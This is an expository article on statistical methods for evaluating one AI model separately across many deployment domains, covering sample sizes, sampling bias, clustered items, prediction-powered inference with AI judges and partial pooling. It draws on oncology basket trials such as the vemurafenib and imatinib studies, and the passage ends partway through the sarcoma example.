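# Statistical designs for evaluating one AI model across many deployment domains at once

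## Testing one model in many settings, and the cancer trials that faced the same problem

Disaggregated evaluation measures an AI model's performance separately in each setting where people use it, instead of reporting one overall score. The same language model may answer billing questions well for a telephone company but summarise contracts badly for a law firm, and an average over both would hide the difference. A *domain* is any setting or category of task for which someone wants a separate score. It consists of *items*, the individual questions, tasks or conversations that an evaluator can grade. The *domain mean* is the average score the model would get if the evaluator graded every item in the domain.

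Evaluators rarely grade every item, because each one costs money to grade. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) divides the cost of evaluation into querying, in which the model carries out the task, and grading, in which a program or a person scores the attempt. A program can grade a mathematics problem with a known answer, so the main cost is querying. A long medical answer also needs an expert to grade it, which adds to the cost of querying. When the items are conversations that customers have already had with a deployed model, evaluators pay only for grading.

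The evaluator has to divide one budget among many domains and decide for each whether the model is good enough to use there. Even a large budget can leave each domain with only a handful of test items. The same shortage can arise when several customers buy the same model from one developer and each tests it alone on its own small dataset, as *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes.

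### What a separate answer for every domain costs

Suppose a company will deploy a model only in domains where its success rate is above 80%, and in one domain the true rate, still unknown, is 90%. The company might pass a domain where the model is inadequate. This is a *false pass*, the counterpart of a type I error in clinical statistics. It might also reject a domain where the model is adequate. The *power* of the test is the probability of passing an adequate domain. A common convention is a false-pass rate of at most 5% and power of 80%.

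The number of items follows from these choices. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the usual formula, which treats the observed success rate as normally distributed. With the company's figures it reads:

n = [ (1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.90 − 0.80) ]² ≈ 83

A normally distributed quantity is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, and more than 0.842 above it 20% of the time. The square roots, 0.4 and 0.3, are the standard deviations of a single item's score when the true rate is 80% and 90%. The denominator is the gap the test has to detect. With 83 items, the company would pass the domain if the observed rate were above about 87%. Because successes come in whole numbers, the handbook's correction adds ten items, for a total of 93.

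Twelve domains then take about 1,000 items, or 1,100 with the correction. Finer distinctions need far more, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed. Telling 85% from 80% takes about 368 items in one domain and 4,400 in twelve. Small samples leave little power. With 20 items in a domain, the company would have to demand a perfect score, since a model with a true rate of 80% gets 19 or more right about 7% of the time. A model with a true rate of 90% gets all 20 right only 12% of the time, so the company would reject most of the domains it should accept.

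Whether 1,000 items is a lot depends on the cost of each one. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle construction finance, running 40 tasks with five attempts each would cost roughly $12 to $57 at list prices, depending on which of three Claude models is used. At the upper figure, 1,000 attempts would cost less than $300, so it probably makes sense to test every domain in full instead of borrowing information across domains. Longer tasks can cost much more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models on a version of the benchmark that includes images. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent through eight benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800. Developers repeat such runs dozens of times while they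 build a system.

Human grading is a separate expense. If an expert takes ten minutes to grade a conversation, 1,000 conversations take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. A method that needs a third fewer items is worth the added statistical complexity when the evaluation involves long agent tasks or expert grading.

### One drug, several cancers

Cancer researchers faced the same kind of shortage because they had too few patients. Many newer cancer drugs act on a particular genetic mutation, and the same mutation can occur in lung, bowel and thyroid tumours. In most of these cancers only a few patients carry it, so recruiting enough people for a separate trial of each cancer would be difficult. A basket trial studies all these cancers under one protocol, and each disease or subtype is called a basket. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Master Protocols for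 Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) defines a basket trial as one "designed to evaluate a drug for multiple diseases, conditions, or disease subtypes".

A well-known example is a trial of the drug vemurafenib, and statisticians have reanalysed its data many times. The drug blocks a protein that the BRAF V600 mutation has left permanently switched on, and about half of melanoma patients with the most common form of the mutation respond to it. *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues, 2015) reports whether it also worked in other cancers with the same mutation. The investigators treated 122 patients from 23 hospitals and clinics, in six cohorts for cancers named in advance and a seventh for all other cancers with the mutation. The main outcome was tumour response at week 8, which for most cancers means the tumours had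 shrunk by at least 30%. There was no control group. The investigators regarded a response rate of 15% as low and 45% as high, and planned to enrol 7, 13 or 19 patients in each cohort, depending on the results as they came in.

Among the patients who could be assessed, 8 of 19 with lung cancer responded, as did 6 of 14 with either of two rare diseases, Erdheim–Chester disease and Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis. None of the 10 patients with colorectal cancer who took vemurafenib alone responded. Laboratory work suggested that colorectal tumours may resist the drug by activating a different growth signal. The shared mutation had been a good reason to expect similar results in every basket, but the expectation was wrong for colorectal cancer. Some baskets also enrolled very few patients, and the breast cancer cohort closed with only one.

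Most basket trials resemble this one. Kasim, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *Basket trials in oncology*, reviewed 146 of them and found that 91% used response rate as a main or secondary outcome. Nearly three quarters were phase II trials, which look for early signs that a drug works before a large confirmatory trial. According to the review *Master protocol trials in oncology*, a basket generally has 20 to 50 patients.

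### Separate, pooled or in between

An analyst with a few patients in each of several baskets can treat each basket as a separate small trial. The equivalent in AI evaluation is a *direct estimate*, which uses only the graded items from one domain. Other baskets can't distort the result, but it may be too imprecise to be useful. In the vemurafenib trial, 1 of 8 patients with bile-duct cancer responded, and the 95% confidence interval for the response rate ran from below 1% to 53%, which is consistent with either a useless drug or an excellent one.

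Full pooling, at the other extreme, computes one rate from all patients. The five cohorts that took vemurafenib alone and were reported separately had 17 responses in 58 patients, or 29%. This rate is much steadier than a single cohort's rate and well above the 15% that the investigators called low. But a decision based on it would also have passed colorectal cancer, where nobody responded. Khodak and colleagues show that the same is true when evaluating AI models, where the pooled average varies little from sample to sample but is biased for individual groups unless all the group means are equal.

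*Partial pooling* lies between the two. It moves each direct estimate part of the way towards a value predicted from all the domains. Statisticians describe this as a domain *borrowing* from the others. Many of the methods are Bayesian, and these all use two terms from FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The *prior* is a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst knows about a quantity before the study. The *posterior* is the distribution the analyst gets by combining the prior with the study's data.

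Suppose an evaluator's prior knowledge about a domain is equivalent to 17 successes in 20 items, and the model then succeeds on 12 of 20 new items. The posterior mean is 29 out of 40, or 72.5%, while the direct estimate is 60%. In partial pooling, most of that prior comes from the other domains, and the data determine its weight (the discussion of partial pooling gives the formula). The 72.5% estimate is better if the 20 items were an unlucky draw, but if the model's true success rate in this domain is 60%, it hides half of the shortfall from 85%.

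Borrowing adds power when response rates are alike across baskets, but when the drug works in only one or two, it can raise the rate of false passes in the others. Nobody has found a way to keep the benefit and remove the risk altogether. In *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials*, Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026) tuned one borrowing design for twelve definitions of success and found that the amount of borrowing depended on the definition. They also give a mathematical counterexample showing that no single test is the most powerful in every scenario.

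Trial teams have been cautious about borrowing. Cunanan, Gonen and colleagues (2016), in *Basket Trials in Oncology*, observed that many investigators run the same small two-stage design in each basket, as if the baskets were unrelated trials. Hyman's team did this too. Seven years later, Kasim and colleagues found very little use of borrowing methods, which they regard as a missed opportunity. A recent review that Sauer and colleagues cite found only 12 trials that let the amount of borrowing depend on the data. The FDA's position gives sponsors some reason for restraint. The agency accepts borrowing where there is enough scientific justification, but its draft also says that separate analysis may be the most appropriate choice in many basket trials because it minimises bias.

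### From patients to test items

The two problems correspond closely enough for the statistical methods to carry over:

| Basket trial | AI evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Drug | Model |
| Basket (a disease or subtype) | Domain |
| Patient | Item |
| Tumour response | Graded score on one item |
| True response rate in a basket | Domain mean |
| Calling the drug active in a cancer where it is not | False pass |

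This table has no row for the shared mutation. Before treating anyone, investigators in a trial can cite the mutation as a biological reason to expect the baskets to behave alike. The closest equivalent in an evaluation is that the same model does the work in every domain. This is a weaker reason, because a model that writes good code may still summarise contracts badly. An evaluator who wants to borrow information across domains needs other grounds for thinking the domains are similar.

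Other differences favour the evaluator. A model can attempt the same item repeatedly, starting fresh each time, whereas a patient can take a first course of a drug only once. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, has 89 tasks, each of which every agent attempts five times. The repeats show how consistently an agent performs a given task, but 445 attempts at 89 tasks still provide less information about a domain than single attempts at 445 different tasks would. Researchers can also run a new diagnostic model on the records of patients from earlier trials, as *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) points out, whereas testing a new drug requires treating new patients.

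Evaluators also have cheap estimates of the scores they have not collected. Kawano and colleagues call these estimates auxiliary information and mention two kinds, the grade an AI judge gives an answer and the share of earlier models that got a question right. The estimates exist for every item, including those no human has graded, and a modest random sample of proper grades is enough to measure and remove their average error. Baseline measurements such as age or tumour stage can serve a similar purpose in a trial, but they seldom predict individual results as well.

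An AI evaluation can cover far more domains than a cancer trial has baskets. Hyman's team planned seven cohorts, while Kawano and colleagues work with 34 task types in one data set and 63 groups of conversations in another. Having more domains makes it easier to judge how much they really differ, which is hard with only five or six. It also creates more chances for error. If a model were exactly at the 80% limit in all 63 domains, separate tests with a 5% false-pass rate would still pass about three of them. There is a separate literature on whether to correct for this.

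AI evaluators have less time than cancer researchers. Enrolment in the vemurafenib trial took more than two years, during which the drug did not change. An AI developer may release several versions of a model in that time, so a domain's score can be out of date soon after evaluators measure it. However, evaluators can also borrow information from the previous version's results on the same items.

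AI evaluators also have, in many cases, a stronger reason than trial designers to guard against false passes. A false pass in a phase II trial usually leads to a larger trial, which has a good chance of exposing the mistake, but a false pass in an AI evaluation may lead directly to deployment. Trial designers have a stronger reason to stop early in a basket that is going badly, because patients whose treatment isn't working lose time and bear side effects, while a failed test item costs only money.

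An evaluator therefore needs to learn from the trial methods how many of one domain's test items they can replace with results from the other domains, and how often doing so will pass the model in a domain where it fails.

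## What a domain's own test items can show

Every method that borrows information across domains starts from each domain's direct estimate. If those estimates are biased, or less precise than the evaluator believes, combining them doesn't fix the problem.

### The average over a fixed set of items

Kawano and colleagues treat each domain as a finite set of items, such as all questions of one type in a benchmark, or all conversations of one type that a customer-support model handled last month. If the domain has N items and the model scores y₁ on the first, y₂ on the second and so on, the domain mean is

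θ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

θ is a fixed number, so the uncertainty comes only from grading n items instead of all N. If the evaluator drew many samples in the same way and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain θ.

Every item must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances can differ, because the evaluator can divide each score by its item's chance before averaging. Suppose a domain has 1,000 conversations, 100 of them flagged by users. Reviewers grade a random half of the flagged ones and find 20 of 50 satisfactory. They also grade a random 5% of the rest and find 40 of 45 satisfactory. The raw success rate is 60 out of 95, or 63%. But each flagged conversation in the sample represents two in the domain, and each of the others represents 20, so the weighted estimate is (20 × 2 + 40 × 20) / 1,000 = 84%.

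When all items have the same chance, the estimate is the plain average of the graded scores. Its standard error is

√[ (1 − n/N) × s² / n ]

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. The factor 1 − n/N is there because the evaluator already knows the scores of the graded items. With 50 of 200 items graded and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. It would be 5.7 points if the same 50 items came from a very large domain.

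Grading all 200 items brings the standard error to zero only for claims about those 200. If the evaluator wants to know how the model will handle next month's conversations, the 200 items are a sample, and some uncertainty remains even after all of them are graded. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, argues that analysts should choose deliberately between a fixed set and a wider population. This choice also determines whether similar items are a problem, as explained below.

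### Selection that nobody controlled

In practice, a conversation often reaches a human grader because someone complained about it or a filter flagged it, and the chance that any other conversation would have been graded is unknown. Kawano and colleagues show the effects of this kind of selection using PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated language models' replies from 1 to 100. They divide its 68,371 rated replies into 63 domains by model and type of conversation. Because every reply has a rating, the mean of each domain is known.

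In PRISM, a participant sees several replies at once and chooses one to continue with. The chosen replies have an average rating of 81.7 and the rejected ones 54.1. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which a chosen reply was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then analysed them as if they were random. They repeated this 100 times at each of several sample sizes. The estimates were too low, and the bias did not shrink as the samples grew. Well under 95% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true domain mean.

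A rough calculation shows why more data makes this worse. If participants chose 40% of the replies in a domain, the domain's true mean is about 65, but a sample drawn this way averages about 61 at any size. With about 108 ratings per domain, a random sample has a typical error of 2.5 points. An interval of the corresponding width, centred nearly four points too low, would contain the true mean about two thirds of the time. Doubling the ratings cuts the typical error to 1.7 points, and the narrower interval would contain the true mean only about 40% of the time.

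The selection in this experiment was not extreme. At the smallest sample size, the correlation between a reply's rating and its being sampled was only about 0.03, and Kawano and colleagues chose the strength of the selection to match the bias of a typical opt-in online survey. A sample of complaints could easily be more biased. The evaluator cannot detect this bias from the graded items, because they contain no information about the ratings of the ungraded ones. An evaluator can model the selection process but cannot test the model's assumptions with the same data.

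Benchmark evaluators have more control because they decide which questions to run. Some let an algorithm choose a small subset that predicted earlier models' full scores well. Kawano and colleagues cite a comparison of such methods in which the new model was more accurate than the models used to fit the predictor, as is usually the case when a developer tests a new release. Under that condition, no method consistently predicted the full score better than the average score on a random subset did.

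### Items that repeat one another

A hundred related test items can provide much less information about a model than a hundred independent ones. Benchmark authors often write several questions about one passage, or fill one template with different names and numbers, and a model that fails one of these items tends to fail the others.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the ratio of the estimate's actual variance to the variance it would have with the same number of independent items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish:

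design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here B is the number of items in a cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores between clusters. If 100 items come from 20 templates with five versions each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the 100 items give about as much information as 33 independent ones. At a success rate of 80%, the 95% interval widens from ±8 points to ±14.

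Real benchmarks can be far worse than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests whether models recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The intraclass correlation averages 0.896 across 30 models, which makes the design effect about 40, so the benchmark's roughly 5,000 questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this widens the interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and three leading models that finished within a point of one another are statistically indistinguishable.

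The same correction affects claims about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 independent prompts without a harmful answer are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with a 5% chance of error. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, has more than enough prompts if they are independent. With a design effect of only 2, they would be equivalent to 260 independent prompts, which is too few.

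An evaluator needs the correction when sampling whole clusters, such as every question about a chosen passage, or when drawing conclusions about tasks beyond the test set. Most people who read a benchmark score want to draw such conclusions. If the evaluator draws single items at random from a fixed set and wants only that set's average, the standard error given earlier is correct even if the set contains near-duplicates.

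When the clusters are known, the standard remedy is to compute the extra variance directly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives Evan Miller's formula for this. For each pair of items in the same cluster, the analyst multiplies the two items' deviations from the average score. The analyst then sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. Pairs that succeed or fail together increase the total. The formula does not assume that all clusters are equally redundant.

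Often nobody has recorded the clusters. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer them from the prompts' text. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts whose embeddings are close. Their Bayesian model treats the number of groups as unknown and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. It gives more weight to groupings that better fit the AI model's results. The overall score is the average of the group success rates, with every group counting equally.

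All 15 benchmarks and subsets examined showed at least some clustering. A test of the method then used four sets of attack prompts and two small language models, with 25 runs of each prompt. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, and grouping reduced the error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

The new scores are harder to interpret. In one set of attacks on the Mamba-2.8B model, the plain average success rate was 31%, with an interval from 22% to 40%. The embedding method gave 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%. Sorting the prompts into groups by hand gave 20%, well outside the embedding method's interval. The results differ partly because the method averages over groups instead of prompts, so its estimate depends on how the groups are drawn. Its interval is narrow because it covers only the groups already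 in the benchmark, which makes it too narrow for a claim about new kinds of attack. The method is probably most useful for warning evaluators that a benchmark contains repetitive items. An evaluator who wants a domain mean should still decide in advance how much weight to give each kind of item.

### Adding cheap predictions

Easily obtained predictions of the scores, such as the verdicts of an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade answers), can make a direct estimate more precise without more grading. The usual method is *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Mozer shows that, for estimating an average, PPI is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976.

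Suppose a domain has 500 conversations. The evaluator first runs the judge on all of them, and it passes 84%. An expert then grades a random 50 and passes 37, or 74%. On the same 50 the judge passed 41, or 82%, so it was too generous by 8 points. The evaluator subtracts this from the judge's overall average and gets 76%. In symbols, with f for the prediction and y for the expert's grade,

PPI estimate = (average of f over all N items) + (average of y − f over the n graded items)

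The calculation can also start from the expert's 74%. The judge passed 82% of the sample but 84% of the whole domain, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average, so the estimate goes up by 2 points, to 76%.

The correction removes the judge's average error, however large, provided that the graded items are a random sample. PPI therefore cannot repair the PRISM samples, which are biased because participants' preferences determined which replies entered them. An AI judge that Kawano and colleagues ran on the same data barely detected those preferences. It scored chosen and rejected replies only about 5 points apart, while the participants' own ratings differed by about 28. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) add in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the predictor must not have been trained on the graded items. Otherwise its errors on them look too small and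 the interval is too narrow.

The correction also has to come from the domain itself. If a judge is too generous by 8 points on billing questions and by 20 on contracts, an average correction of 14 leaves the contracts estimate 6 points too high. Mozer derives this kind of bias for experiments that compare two groups and shows that grading more items does not reduce it.

### Protection against a poor predictor

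The standard error of a PPI estimate has the same form as before, with the spread of the errors y − f in place of the spread of the scores. Accurate predictions give small errors and a narrow interval. Poor predictions can make the errors more variable than the scores, and PPI then gives a wider interval than ignoring the judge would.

The tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

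tuned estimate = (average of y over the graded items) + λ × (average of f over all items − average of f over the graded items)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the plain average. When N is large, the λ that minimises the variance is the slope from a regression of grades on predictions, which is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f. Survey statisticians call the estimator with this λ the generalised regression estimator. If the predictions carry no information about the grades, the slope is close to zero and the judge has almost no effect on the estimate.

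*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas that use a judge's error rates to calculate how many fewer graded items are needed. The table shows the results for two hypothetical judges in a domain where the model's true success rate is 80% and ungraded items far outnumber graded ones.

| | Better judge | Weaker judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers it passes | 90% | 80% |
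| Bad answers it rejects | 70% | 40% |
| Correlation with the expert's grades | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Variance with ordinary PPI, compared with no judge | 13% lower | 74% higher |
| Best λ | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Variance with the best λ, compared with no judge | 34% lower | 4% lower |

As a rule of thumb, the number of graded items needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's grades and the expert's. Telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes 83 graded items, and the better judge would reduce that to about 57. The reduction is only about a third, even though this judge agrees with the expert 86% of the time, because a judge that passed every answer would agree 80% of the time without reducing the number at all.

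Kawano and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded questions for each. The plain average had a typical error of 8.2 points. They then used an earlier model's right and wrong answers as the prediction. Two such models had correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 with phi-4's results, and ordinary PPI raised the error to more than 10 points with either one. The tuned version reduced λ to about a third and kept the error between 8.0 and 8.2. The share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.61, and lowered the error to 7.4 points with or without tuning. This reduction is smaller than the rule of thumb implies, probably because part of the correlation comes from some task types being harder than others, which doesn't help estimate the average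 within one type.

This protection is less reliable when few items are graded, because the evaluator must also estimate λ from them. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, tuning beats the plain average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 graded items and 0.5 with six. Using the same items to choose λ and to compute the interval also makes the interval too narrow. On a set of protein-structure predictions with a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value 87% of the time. Using each half of the labels to choose λ for the other half removes the bias but raises the correlation needed for tuning to beat the plain average.

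Another remedy is to estimate λ using data from other domains. Kawano and colleagues fit one slope to the graded items of all domains together. If that slope fits a domain badly, the domain's estimate loses precision, but its own graded items still correct the average error. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use the other domains to learn a curve that converts judge scores into expected human grades. They prove that, with enough labels, linearly rescaling the judge's scores gains nothing over ordinary tuning, so the other domains then help only if the relation between scores and grades is curved.

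In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) give up the guarantee against bias. They estimate the judge's two error rates together with the model's failure rate, and keep the error rates within a range that the graded items support. This reduced mean squared error by up to roughly 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to 30% in a version that groups answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The bias matters for a pass-or-fail decision because it could make an inadequate domain pass.

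### The limit on precision

With the best λ, Emmenegger and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − n/N) × S² × (1 − ρ²)

where S² is the variance of the scores in the domain and ρ is now the correlation between predictions and grades. A better predictor reduces the last factor, but the variance still falls only in proportion to 1/n, and n counts the domain's own graded items. Scoring more conversations with the judge hardly helps, because the average prediction is already known and the remaining uncertainty is all in the correction.

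For a large domain with ten graded items, a success rate of 80% and a predictor with a correlation of 0.6 (about as good as the best one for phi-4), the 95% interval is roughly ±20 points, compared with ±25 without the predictor. That interval runs from 60% to 100%, which is too wide to show whether the model meets an 80% limit. Halving it would require grading 40 items in total or finding a predictor with a correlation of about 0.92.

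## Partial pooling: how other domains move an estimate

When grading more items in a domain is too expensive, the evaluator can use results from other domains. A two-level statistical model determines how far those results move the domain's estimate.

### A model with two levels

Let yᵢ be the direct estimate for domain i and θᵢ its true domain mean. The standard model gives each of them a normal distribution:

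yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, dᵢ)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

The upper line describes how sampling error scatters the direct estimate around the true mean, with variance dᵢ, the square of the standard error. The lower line describes how the domains' true means scatter around a common centre μ, with standard deviation τ, the *between-domain spread*. Random sampling of items justifies the upper line, but the lower line is an assumption that an evaluator needs outside reasons to believe.

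Suppose for now that the evaluator knows μ and τ. A plausible value of θᵢ has to be reasonably close to the domain's own score and also to the centre. By Bayes' rule, the most probable value is the one that minimises

(yᵢ − θᵢ)² / dᵢ + (θᵢ − μ)² / τ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (yᵢ − θᵢ) / dᵢ = (θᵢ − μ) / τ². Solving for θᵢ gives the partially pooled estimate:

estimate = γᵢ × yᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) × μ, where γᵢ = τ² / (τ² + dᵢ)

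Direct estimates vary between domains partly because the true means differ and partly because of sampling error. The weight γᵢ is the share of that variance due to true differences. If τ is zero, the weight is zero and every domain gets the same estimate, as in full pooling. If τ is much larger than the standard error, the weight is close to one and the direct estimates hardly move. The variance of the new estimate is γᵢ × dᵢ, which is smaller than dᵢ.

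### Eight domains, worked through

Suppose a model attempts 25 items in each of eight domains and succeeds on 22, 23, 21, 22, 23, 22, 21 and 13 of them. The estimate of μ is the average success rate, 167 out of 200, or 0.835. The sampling variance of one domain's score at that rate is 0.835 × 0.165 / 25, or about 0.0055.

The eight scores have a variance of 0.0171. Sampling error explains about 0.0055 of this, and the remaining 0.0116 is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 11 percentage points. The weight is 0.0116 / 0.0171, or about 0.68. For the weak domain the estimate becomes

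0.68 × 0.52 + 0.32 × 0.835 ≈ 0.62

| Successes out of 25 | Number of domains | Direct estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | 2 | 92% | 89% |
| 22 | 3 | 88% | 87% |
| 21 | 2 | 84% | 84% |
| 13 | 1 | 52% | 62% |

Every estimate moves about a third of the way toward 83.5%, which shifts the weak domain by 10 points and every other domain by less than 3.

The calculation has the same effect as adding 12 imaginary items to each domain and scoring the model at 83.5% on them. The number 12 is 25 × d / τ². In the weak domain, the model would get 10 of the 12 right, for a total of 23 out of 37, or 62%. The number of imaginary items is the same however many real ones a domain has, so the other domains affect its estimate less as real items accumulate. With the same τ, the weight on a domain's own score would be about 0.3 with five items and 0.9 with 100.

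Partial pooling reduces the standard error from 7.4 points to 6.1. The true improvement is smaller, because 6.1 is calculated as if μ and τ were known, but the evaluator estimated both from only eight domains.

The estimates also depend on the choice of d. The calculation above used the same sampling variance for every domain, but the variance for a success rate of 52% is larger, about 0.0100. Using that figure for the weak domain would lower its weight to 0.54 and raise its estimate to 67%. However, separate variances are hard to estimate from small samples. A domain with 25 successes out of 25 would have an estimated sampling variance of zero, so its estimate would stay at 100%. Khodak and colleagues therefore use a single per-item variance for all groups and divide it by the number of items in each group, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

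When domains have different numbers of items, the evaluator estimates μ with an average that weights domain i by 1 / (τ² + dᵢ). The calculation needs only each domain's average score, its number of items and an estimate of the variance. Khodak and colleagues point out that customers who won't share their test data may be willing to share these summaries.

### Passes and failures on the logit scale

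The normal model works less well when success rates are near 0% or 100%, where intervals can extend past the possible range. For items that a model either passes or fails, statisticians usually model the number of successes directly. If domain i has xᵢ successes in nᵢ items and a true success rate pᵢ, the model is

xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

ηᵢ = log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] ~ N(μ, τ²)

The quantity ηᵢ is the *logit* of the success rate. It is 0 at 50% and can take any positive or negative value. Adding 1 to it raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 90% only to 96%. The centre and the spread are now in logit units.

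There is no longer a closed formula for the estimate, but the most probable value satisfies a similar balance:

xᵢ − nᵢpᵢ = (ηᵢ − μ) / τ²

The left side is the observed number of successes minus the number the estimate predicts. A centre of 84% (a logit of 1.66) and a τ of 0.6 fit the eight domains reasonably well. With these values, a rate of 64% satisfies the equation for the weak domain. It predicts 16 successes, three more than observed, so the left side is −3. Its logit is 0.58, so the right side is (0.58 − 1.66) / 0.36, which is also −3. The normal model gave nearly the same answer, 62%.

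The two versions treat the strong domains differently. On the logit scale, the sampling variance is roughly 1 / [np(1 − p)], which is smallest at a rate of 50%. The weak domain therefore has the most precise logit of the eight, and its own score has a weight of about 0.69, compared with about 0.40 for the score of a domain at 92%.

Trial statisticians often subtract a reference rate before they pool. Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, explain that some cancers respond better than others to any treatment, so similar response rates may be implausible even for a drug that helps with every cancer. For each cancer, the analyst can instead take the logit of the response rate on the new drug, subtract the logit of the rate under standard treatment, and pool these differences. An AI evaluator could likewise subtract the previous model version's score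 in each domain and pool the improvements.

Partial pooling still moves a poor result towards the others when the estimates are adjusted for a reference rate. In a made-up example in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, 6 of 29 patients (21%) respond to a new drug for a cancer where standard treatment achieves 30%, a difference of −0.50 in logits. Borrowing from the other cancers moves the estimated difference to zero, so the new drug appears exactly as good as the standard one.

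### A smaller total error

Partial pooling can also reduce error when the true means do not come from a common distribution. Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that, with three or more means to estimate, the separate averages are not the most accurate set of estimates. He and Willard James published a simple improvement in 1961. Suppose there are k domains, and their direct estimates are independent and normal with the same known variance d. The version that shrinks towards the average score ȳ is

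estimate = ȳ + [1 − (k − 3) × d / S] × (yᵢ − ȳ)

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the direct estimates and ȳ. With four or more domains, the expected squared error, added up over all of them, is smaller than that of the direct estimates whatever the true means are. The domains need not be related. If they are very different, S is large and the estimates hardly move, so the gain is tiny.

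In the eight-domain example, S is 0.1198 and the factor in square brackets is 0.77, so the weak domain's estimate moves to 59%. Replacing k − 3 with k − 1 in the same expression gives the earlier weight of 0.68.

The theorem concerns the total, and the error for a particular domain can rise. Suppose that the true rates are 88% in seven domains and 52% in the eighth, and that the evaluator always uses a weight of 0.68 and a centre of 83.5%. The expected squared error in a domain is then

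γ² × d + (1 − γ)² × (θᵢ − μ)²

Shrinkage reduces the sampling error (the left-hand term) but adds squared bias (the right-hand term). The typical error falls from 7.4 points to 5.2 in each of the seven strong domains and rises from 7.4 points to 11.3 in the weak one. The total squared error across all eight domains still falls by 27%. In general, with the weight τ² / (τ² + d), shrinkage increases the error in any domain whose true mean is more than √(2τ² + d) from the centre, a distance of 17 points here.

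An evaluator can see which domain has a low score, but not which is truly weak. If the domain means follow the model's normal distribution, some of the domains that score 52% were unlucky, and the true means of all domains with that score average about 62%. The partially pooled estimate is then right on average for domains that score 52%, even though it is too high on average for domains whose true rate is 52%. This defence of partial pooling depends entirely on the assumed distribution. The James–Stein theorem avoids that assumption but gives no guarantee about any single domain, so it is little help to a company deciding whether to use a model for contracts.

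The theorem is also poorly suited to domains with different sample sizes. An extension by Mary Ellen Bock allows unequal variances, but it moves every estimate by the same proportion, even those based on many items. Khodak and colleagues found that Bock's extension often did worse than the plain pooled average when samples were small. They prefer weights like γᵢ, which keep the estimates for well-measured domains closer to those domains' own scores.

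### Ten sarcomas and one drug

Trials of this kind began using the hierarchical model with a study of imatinib, a drug that had worked well in one type of sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue. Sarcomas make up less than 1% of cancers and have many subtypes, so even ten hospitals together could expect only one or two patients a month with some subtypes. In *Hierarchical Bayesian approaches to phase II trials in diseases with multiple subtypes*, Thall, Wathen and colleagues (2003) designed a trial to find which of ten subtypes had a response rate of at least 30%, using the logit model to connect the subtypes. A patient counted as a responder if the tumour had shrunk by at least half after two months, or if the disease was no worse after four months.

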